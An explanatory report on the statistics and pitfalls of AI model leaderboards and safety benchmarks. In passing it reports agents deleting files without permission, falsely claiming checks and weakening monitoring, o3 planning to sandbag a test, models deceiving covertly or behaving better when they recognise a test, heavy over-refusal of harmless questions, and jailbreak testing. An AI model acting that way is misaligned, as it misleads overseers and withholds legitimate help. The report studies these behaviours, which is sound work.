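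The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. A model that declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong should have a better ratio on the rest. Since the Claude models' ratios were no better than o3's, either they had less knowledge of these subjects or they declined many questions they could have answered correctly.

Refusing more can also make a model worse on most measures. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, while Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right. Per 100 questions, that is about 5 right and 14 wrong for Sonnet, and 19 right and 19 wrong for Opus. Opus scores higher on accuracy and on right answers minus wrong ones. Sonnet still has a lower hallucination rate, 15% compared with 23% for Opus, because it refused more questions.

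The category "refused" also includes responses given for different reasons. Sonnet declined for privacy reasons to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, while Opus named it and was marked correct. Asked for the title of the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, Sonnet replied that it had no reliable information, and the grader counted this as a refusal. Opus wrote that the video was difficult to identify, and the grader marked that as correct.

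Grading was harder still in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of this gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide a dislike of families and disabled people from prospective tenants. Sonnet refused and passed, while Opus listed lawful ways to screen tenants without first refusing, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so an uncorrected ranking would have penalised it for how it refuses.

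A model can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. The Claude models resisted some attacks in less widely spoken languages, apparently because they hadn't understood the prompts.

OpenAI warned that it wasn't aiming for an exact comparison, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Some of the problems were specific:

- OpenAI's API has a developer message, a level of instruction that Anthropic's lacks, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. In a test where a mathematics tutor must not reveal the answer, adding it raised o3 above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Using only the features that both companies offer therefore understated how well OpenAI's models can follow a customer's instructions.
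- In a test of conflicting instructions, people had found the adversarial conversations while working with particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word, which could easily miss weaknesses that only Claude has.
- OpenAI had developed almost all of its 13 scenarios about scheming (deception and similar misbehaviour by agents) against its own smaller reasoning models. The two companies' models came out almost level. If the scenarios were unusually hard for OpenAI's models, a neutral set might have put those models ahead.

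According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, Anthropic cautioned that it had not tried to recreate real-world situations and wanted to see the most worrying things the models might attempt. A model that misbehaves in 10% of such scenarios may do so far less often in ordinary use, and the order of the models could differ too.

### Model or service

The two companies tested the models with outside safeguards relaxed, so they were evaluating something between a bare model and the service that customers use. Researchers running larger safety comparisons have to decide which of these to grade.

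AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard and counts the replies that break its rules. It lists results for "AI systems", which can include a provider's filters, separately from those for "bare models", which have no extra guardrails. A reader who merged the two lists would be comparing some models with filters and others without. Most grades are relative to a reference built from open-weight models, but the top grade requires fewer than one violation per thousand replies. AILuminate doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused everything would do extremely well.

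The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies, has used its joint tests largely to compare testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. Using a single model made it easier to trace differences in the results to the testers' procedures. The network reported that small differences in method affected the results, as did techniques for making the model run more efficiently. A later exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. These exercises give some idea of how much careful testers' results can differ for the same model, but little indication of how a long list of models would rank.

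Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and HELM has run it on 81 models. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains, HELM sends each request directly and uses its own classifier to judge the replies. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. HELM therefore measures whether a model refuses direct requests, while the original measures whether it keeps refusing under attack. Comparing scores from both in one table would be almost meaningless.

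Testing a model through its API doesn't establish how its chat app behaves. Wang and colleagues found one of the widest gaps between the API and the app in sycophancy, a safety-related behaviour.

### Arena's rankings of agents

In October 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, introduced an Alignment Index that compares misbehaviour by 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions from real use. Failures included deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have performed checks. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones.

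The sessions come from people using agents for their own work. In one recent week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in its Agent Mode. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research (10.8%), planning and brainstorming (10.6%) and work with images or video (10.2%). About three-quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and 41% ran commands on a computer.

This mix makes the sessions realistic but complicates a ranking, because an agent that runs fewer commands has fewer chances to delete a file. Suppose two models each delete something they shouldn't in 2% of the sessions where they run commands. If one runs commands in 60% of its sessions and the other in 30%, their overall rates are 1.2% and 0.6%, and the more active model looks twice as dangerous. Assigning models to users at random would balance the initial requests but not the rest of the session, because the model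 decides which tools to use, and people may give longer or harder work to an agent that is doing well. Models released at different times may also have different users and tasks.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a smaller study of 8,600 real transcripts, has a similar problem. In one public dataset, it found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions, and of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. But each model had worked on a different, non-random part of the data, so the paper advises against comparing the models. Arena has about ten times as many sessions, which reduces random error but doesn't make the models' tasks more alike.

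A high rank on the Alignment Index also doesn't show that a model is honest in every way. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks near the top, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 54%. A model can report that it skipped a check but fail to indicate when it lacks a fact, or the reverse.

In December, Arena published a separate safety ranking based on the same tasks for every model. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models tried each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether the tested models had actually helped.

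| | Share of runs that complied | Requests with at least one compliant run in five |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |

The lowest rate per run was 3.6%, for Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines. If MiniMax's model had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every run, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. It actually did so with 68.3%, so its failures were concentrated on certain requests. Asking again helps an attacker, but less than it would if the runs were independent.

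Agents can also act before they refuse. In 29.5% of cases, the model ended by refusing but had already taken some action. A harness that checked only the final message would have marked those cases as safe. The model complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text.

Arena has not yet run this test on proprietary models, but it plans to. The choice of judges will matter more then, because Arena reported in September that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

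### Tests that models recognise

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Let $u$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, $s$ the rate when it does, and $r$ the share of tests it recognises. The measured rate is

$$m=(1-r)\,u+r\,s$$

Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time when they think a situation is real and never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 10% of the tests and the second recognises 80%, their measured rates will be 18% and 4%. The second will look far safer, although both would misbehave equally often in real use.

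Models differ in how well they recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, other leading models also beat chance, and the human baseline was 0.92. Current models may well be better at it. When Anthropic (2026) looked for misbehaviour in agents built on 14 models from six developers, it saw signs in some runs that the agents recognised the test, and it could not rule out subtler forms of recognition.

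An evaluator could leave out the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but models differ in how openly they reason. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even as it deceived. If the same is true of thoughts about tests, the filter would remove more of one model's runs than another's. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In one scenario, OpenAI told o3 that it was being tested and led it to believe that a high score would cause it to lose knowledge. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get some answers wrong on purpose.

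Differences in how often models recognise tests could even make safety look like a single trait. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others, apart from self-preservation. The paper takes this as a sign of a general alignment factor. But models that recognised more of the scenarios as tests might also have behaved better in general, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

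Transcripts of real work largely avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, which is one reason the study of coding agents used them, but the models in such transcripts don't all face the same tasks. Arena's December test compromises by giving every model the same requests, taken from real conversations, although its sandbox has no internet connection, which may still reveal that it is a test.

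## How large a difference must be to rank twenty systems

Even if an evaluator handles the prompts, settings and grading perfectly, a model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. The standard error measures how much a model's score on the sample typically differs from its score on the whole collection.

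Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. It earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p$ and the variance of one question's score is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 69% to 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For the same score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

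### Two models on the same questions

If two reports give only total scores, a reader has to combine the two standard errors as $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. For two models near 75% on GPQA-Diamond, the combined standard error is about 4.4 points. A reader who has the results for each question can estimate the difference more precisely, because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it.

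Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference on each question is 1, −1 or 0. Its average is $(b-c)/n$ and the average of its square is $(b+c)/n$. The variance is the second of these minus the square of the first, which leads to

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the first model gets 150 of the 198 questions right, the second gets 142, and both get 130 of the same questions right. Then $b=20$ and $c=12$. The first model leads by 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 if we calculate it from the totals alone. But the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 9.6 points, so the second model could be better. With 32 disagreements, the first model would have to win at least 22, a lead of 6.1 points, for the interval to exclude zero.

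If the true lead is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points in this example, the test will miss it about half the time, because the sample will show a smaller lead. For an 80% chance of detection, the true lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking each question several times removes some of the randomness in the replies, but the evaluator is still using the same questions. If $x$ is a model's average score on a question, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its individual answers around that average, and it answers each question $K$ times, the variance of its overall score is

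$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $E[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. On 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points with one answer per question and 2.5 with four. More repeats cannot bring it below 2.1. Treating the four sets of answers as 792 separate questions would understate the standard error at 1.8 points.

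Miller also calculates the smallest lead that a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time if two such models' average scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. He gets 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. An arithmetic slip makes both figures too high. He uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the averages, but his assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with ten answers per question, the test could not reliably separate most neighbours in a crowded table.

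Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. On a true/false test, if a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will always get the first right and the second wrong at zero. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its scores differ more between questions. If the chances of success are again spread evenly, the total variance at temperature zero is the same as for a single answer at a temperature of 1.

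The formulas so far assume independent questions, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between questions in the same group. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

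Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly with GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each arithmetic problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small Qwen mathematics model on each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in 99% of the draws from 100 templates, but in only 51% of the draws from 10.

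If a test has $V$ questions from each source and a correlation of $\rho$ between questions from the same source, the usual approximation is that the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.74, the factor is 2.8. Qiu measured a higher ratio, 3.5, because his 100 templates were a large share of all those available, which made his baseline unusually precise.

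Sources matter less on SWE-bench Verified, whose software problems come from 12 repositories. The correlation within a repository was typically about 0.03. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones. A sample from one or two repositories contains almost no information about how repositories differ, so Qiu used public results from ten earlier systems. These predicted the typical increase to within 3% for samples from two or more repositories.

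### Very small tests

If a model gets all 30 AIME problems right, the standard error formula gives zero, as though the model could never make a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this formula for small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell curve behind the usual interval. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed questions, also performed badly.

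One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 30 out of 30 runs from 88.6% to 100%. For a score of 75% on 198 questions, it differs from the ordinary normal-approximation interval by only about half a point at each end.

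Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the results. Suppose two models solve 27 and 24 of the 30 AIME problems. Based on these totals alone, the probability that the first model is better is about 85%, despite its ten-point lead.

The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did at least as well as the usual formula. Miller's formulas remain adequate for independent samples of several hundred questions or more, unless the score is very close to 0 or 100%.

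### Twenty equal models

Twenty models form $20\times19/2=190$ pairs. If all twenty were equally good, an evaluator who tested each pair at the 5% level would find 9.5 significant differences on average, all of them false. These false differences tend to cluster, because one model that was lucky with the questions can beat many others.

Twenty equally capable models won't get equal scores. If the errors in their scores are independent, the best and worst scores will be about 3.7 standard errors apart on average. At 75% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, that is 11.5 points. A reader could easily mistake that spread for a real ranking, with clear leaders and a weak group at the bottom.

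The actual spread would be smaller because the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers all twenty scores and leaves the gaps largely unchanged. If every pair disagrees on 32 questions, as in the earlier example, the expected gap between first and last falls to about 7.5 points. The winner would lead the runner-up by about 0.9 points on average, and would have no advantage on a new set of questions.

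The simplest way to avoid false differences is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 190 pairs is then tested at the 0.026% level, which requires a lead of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table shows the required leads if two equal models disagree on 16% of the questions.

| Comparison | 198 questions | 1,000 questions | 14,000 questions |
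|---|---|---|---|
| Two models chosen in advance | 5.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
| One model chosen in advance, against 19 others | 8.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.0 point |
| All 190 pairs | 10.4 points | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |

Twenty models spread evenly over 24 points, as in the example based on MÖVE, are about 1.3 points apart. With 198 questions, an evaluator could separate only models at least about eight places apart. With 14,000 independent questions, the evaluator could barely separate adjacent models. The middle row doesn't apply to a model the evaluator picks because it came first, since that choice depends on all the scores.

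Other corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method sorts the pairs from the strongest evidence to the weakest and tests the first at 5% divided by 190, the second at 5% divided by 189, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the questions to estimate how correlated the comparisons are, which usually allows smaller differences to count as significant.

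None of these corrections accounts for checking the results repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equal models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. With Holm's correction at the 5% level, 30% to 51% of runs contained at least one false ranking claim, depending on the pairwise test. With a single planned check, the rate was under 4%. An evaluator who stops as soon as the order looks clear therefore needs a different method.

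Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on one model against another. On each question, the gambler stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current capital. The capital is multiplied by $1+\lambda$ if only the first model is right and by $1-\lambda$ if only the second is right. Unless the first model is better, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, no matter how often the evaluator checks.

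In the GPQA-Diamond example, a gambler who staked a quarter of the capital each time would end with

$$1.25^{20}\times0.75^{12}\approx2.7$$

units. That is far short of 20, let alone the 7,600 that a Bonferroni correction over both directions of all 190 pairs would require. The full method averages several stakes and combines evidence across models, so it can confirm some differences that Bonferroni would miss. In the simulation with 200 checks, it made a false claim in only 1.6% of runs.

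### Rank intervals and tiers

Pairwise tests can also show how uncertain a model's rank is. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus those that are significantly worse. If three of twenty models are significantly better than model X and nine are significantly worse, X ranks between 4th and 11th.

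Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that resampling the questions many times and reporting the range of ranks a model gets is unreliable when models are tied. In their simulations with ties, these ranges contained all the ranks a model could correctly be given only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

The width of a rank interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) examined 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompts. Treating all 570,000 question-prompt combinations as separate observations gave every model a clear rank, but only on the existing test. To generalise to new subjects, the paper averaged the results within each subject and treated the subjects as a sample. The intervals then overlapped,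 and any of three models could have been fourth.

Treating the prompts as the sample gave nearly the same clear ranking as treating every combination separately, even with only 57 prompts. Differences between subjects therefore mattered more than differences between prompts. One prompt may still be too few, because its random effect is about 7.5 times as large as that of an average over 57 prompts.

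With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest using an indifference margin, testing whether one model leads another by more than, say, two points. Models can then share a rank because the evidence is weak or because the difference is too small to matter.

Khosravi and Huo turn pairwise results into tiers. A model's tier is one plus the length of the longest chain of proven differences above it. If A is proven better than B, and B is proven better than C, then C is in the third tier or lower. They tested this on the twenty highest-scoring of 395 models from Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through each benchmark, they counted the pairs they could already place in the order the full benchmark would give.

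| Benchmark | Pairs resolved halfway | Average number of tiers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 22% | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 1.1 |

With half of MMLU, about 7,000 questions, the method could sort the top twenty models into only three tiers because their scores were so close. With the same number of questions, it resolved 91% of the pairs among twenty models spread across the whole leaderboard. By the end of MMLU, it resolved 99% of the pairs among the top twenty, but it had seen nearly every question by then. That figure therefore describes the order on MMLU itself and doesn't show how the models would rank on new questions.

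A model may be in the first tier because nothing has been proven about it, so it isn't necessarily better than every model in the second.

### Combining several benchmarks

A plain mean gives every benchmark the same nominal weight, but a benchmark on which scores vary widely has more influence on the order. Multiple-choice tests add another complication because guessing earns points. For its second Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face rescaled each score $s$ so that the chance level $g$ became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 100:

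$$s'=100\times\frac{s-g}{100-g}$$

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* illustrates this with two models and two tests, one open-ended and one with two options per question.

| | Open-ended test | Two-option test | Raw mean | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

Model A leads on the raw mean only because of points that guessing could have earned. The rescaled means treat B's below-chance score of 40 as zero. Without that rule, the score would become −20, B's mean would be −5, and A would lead again. Rescaling also changes each test's weight in the mean, because it doubles every gap above chance on a two-option test but increases those on a ten-option test by only 11%.

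An index can instead set its weights openly. Artificial Analysis gives these weights in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index:

| Evaluation | What it tests | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 1 | 15% | Uses a rating |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows | 657 | 1 | 5% | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
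| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | 132 | 3 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 3 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 70 | 3 | 15% | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level science problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for few hallucinations | 0.003 for accuracy |
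| HLE-Diamond | Expert-written questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.01 |

Four CritPt problems, solved on every attempt, are worth a full index point. That equals Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra when Artificial Analysis announced this generation of the index in October. If the tests are independent and test $k$ has weight $w_k$, the standard error of the whole index is

$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,SE_k^2}$$

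For a model that averages 50% on each test, the four coding and science evaluations alone could contribute up to 1.5 points of error. The thousands of questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond do little to reduce that error. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the error in the difference between their scores, but a one-point difference is still a weak basis for ranking them.

AA-Briefcase enters the index as an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 rating points add 0.75 to the index. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins, so later arrivals don't change its index score. Sebastian Raschka points out that the published Elo can still move, so a model's displayed category scores may not average exactly to its official total.

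An index's weights depend on what the index is for. In its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Briefcase 30% in an index for finance and accounting, twice its weight in the main index. If two models rank in opposite orders on these indexes, both rankings may be correct.

### When other models decide the order

HELM's mean win rate isn't affected by differences in scale between tests, but, as the earlier example showed, a third model's scores can decide which of two others leads. Adding models can also change the order of those already ranked. Zhang and Hardt (2024) construct an example with nine tests and four models, here called A, B, C and D, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*.

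| Tests | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Four tests | A, B, D, C |
| Three tests | B, D, C, A |
| Two tests | C, A, B, D |

A beats B on six of the nine tests, so it leads if they are the only two models. Adding the others changes the total number of wins:

| Models in the comparison | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |
| A, B, C and D | 16 | 19 |

(Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A in the last row, but their rankings give 16.) B overtakes A, though neither model's results change, because B beats D on all nine tests while A beats D on only six. An evaluator who adds a few weak models to a table could therefore change its winner unintentionally.

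This follows from Arrow's impossibility theorem in voting theory. Zhang and Hardt treat tests as voters and models as candidates. A benchmark that combines at least three tests using only their rankings, and accepts any possible set of rankings, can't meet three reasonable conditions at once: no single test determines the result, a model that beats another on every test ranks above it, and the order of two models doesn't depend on a third.

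Mean scores avoid this problem, and a newer leaderboard from Stanford CRFM, the centre behind HELM, reports them. But means are sensitive to the spread of scores on each test. Suppose A leads B by 10 points on one test and trails by 8 on another, so A's mean is one point higher. If the evaluator replaces half of the first test's answer key with random answers, A's lead there falls to about 5 points. A still wins that test, but B's mean is now about 1.5 points higher.

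Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could alter the rankings of 18 benchmarks. They added random answers to the seven that average scores, and changed which other models were in the comparison for the eleven that combine rankings. A benchmark's overall ranking could change more when its tests ranked the models more differently, because the winner then depends on how the tests are weighted.

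Their measure searches for the most damaging changes, so ordinary revisions would usually have less effect. A stable benchmark is not necessarily better, since repeating one test ten times would give a perfectly stable ranking that covers only one skill. For a diverse benchmark, showing the separate scores alongside the total lets readers apply their own weights.

### When an index changes its tests

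A new version of an index changes both the tests and their weights. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.0 to 4.1, in the June update described earlier, some models lost far more points than others. The older scores below come from two third-party copies, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) and, for Kimi K2.6, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis.

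| Model | Access | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

Claude's lead over MiniMax grew from about 7 points to 12, and DeepSeek went from more than two points behind Kimi to one point ahead. The copies don't give reasoning settings for every model, so some of the change could come from a different setting. The index had also changed its tests, so someone who compared a May table with a late June one might wrongly conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind.

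An earlier update reversed the order of two leading models. Under version 3.0, according to the news site Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Under version 4.0, Claude scored 49 and Gemini 48.

If models change rank between versions, no fixed adjustment can convert old scores into new ones. The evaluator has to run the older models, if they are still available, on the new tests. Otherwise, readers can compare models only on the individual tests that both versions share, and only if the evaluator ran those tests in the same way. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's 58 on version 5.0 doesn't show that it is worse than Opus 4.8, which scored 61 on version 4.0.

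## Leaderboards built from users' votes

For Arena's main leaderboard, visitors to its website write the prompts and judge the replies. There is no answer key or fixed set of questions. The project started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

### From a vote to a rating

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

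Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single rating. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the chance that $i$ wins is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 20 points should win 52.9% of their battles, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64.0%. A model that leads by 400 points should win ten battles for every one it loses.

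Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It can also compare models that never met. If A wins 64% of its battles against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

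Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. For a model with $N$ votes against opponents of known strength, the standard error of its rating is therefore roughly

$$SE\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt N}$$

This comes to 11 points for 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model, and about 1 point for 100,000 votes.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. This is a rank interval like those described earlier, but Arena counts one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. If two models each have an interval of ±10 points, Arena separates them only when they are more than 20 points apart. An ordinary test of the difference would require about 14. Arena's rule is still less strict than the Bonferroni correction for all pairs in a table of twenty models.

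### What votes avoid and what they add

Votes don't require answer extraction, because a person can understand "The term is homeostasis" without a letter in a fixed place. Developers also can't train on an answer key, because there isn't one. New prompts arrive every day, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample were repeated word for word in January 2025.

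The mix of users and prompts also changes. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could have gained points over that period without changing. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that these battles have longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters in them favoured the reply on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its calculation to correct for both biases.

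A single rating also averages over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B in 70% of battles, and the other 40% choose B in 80%. The two models tie overall, although each group has a clear preference. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against relying on one ranking because preferences vary by language and task. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used Arena votes to test the assumption of one rating per model and found that it fails for models that resemble each other. More flexible methods, which allow A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, predicted new votes hardly any better.

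Retiring models distorts the ratings when the prompts change. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If both kinds were equally common, B would win 55% of their battles, giving it a lead of 35 points. If Arena retired D while nearly all the prompts were of the first kind, B's lead calculated from the votes would be 382 points. Other models' ratings would shift too, because all the ratings depend on each other.

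### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to prefer long replies with plenty of formatting. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, tried to separate this taste from the quality of the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds the difference in style between the two replies to the Bradley–Terry calculation. For replies of $L_A$ and $L_B$ tokens, the difference in length is

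$$\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS treated the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages similarly and put all four measures on a common scale. It then estimated the ratings and each measure's effect on the votes together.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length was worth about 43 rating points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for formatting rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, probably because long replies tend to have more formatting.

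The adjustment moved some models a long way on the overall leaderboard.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
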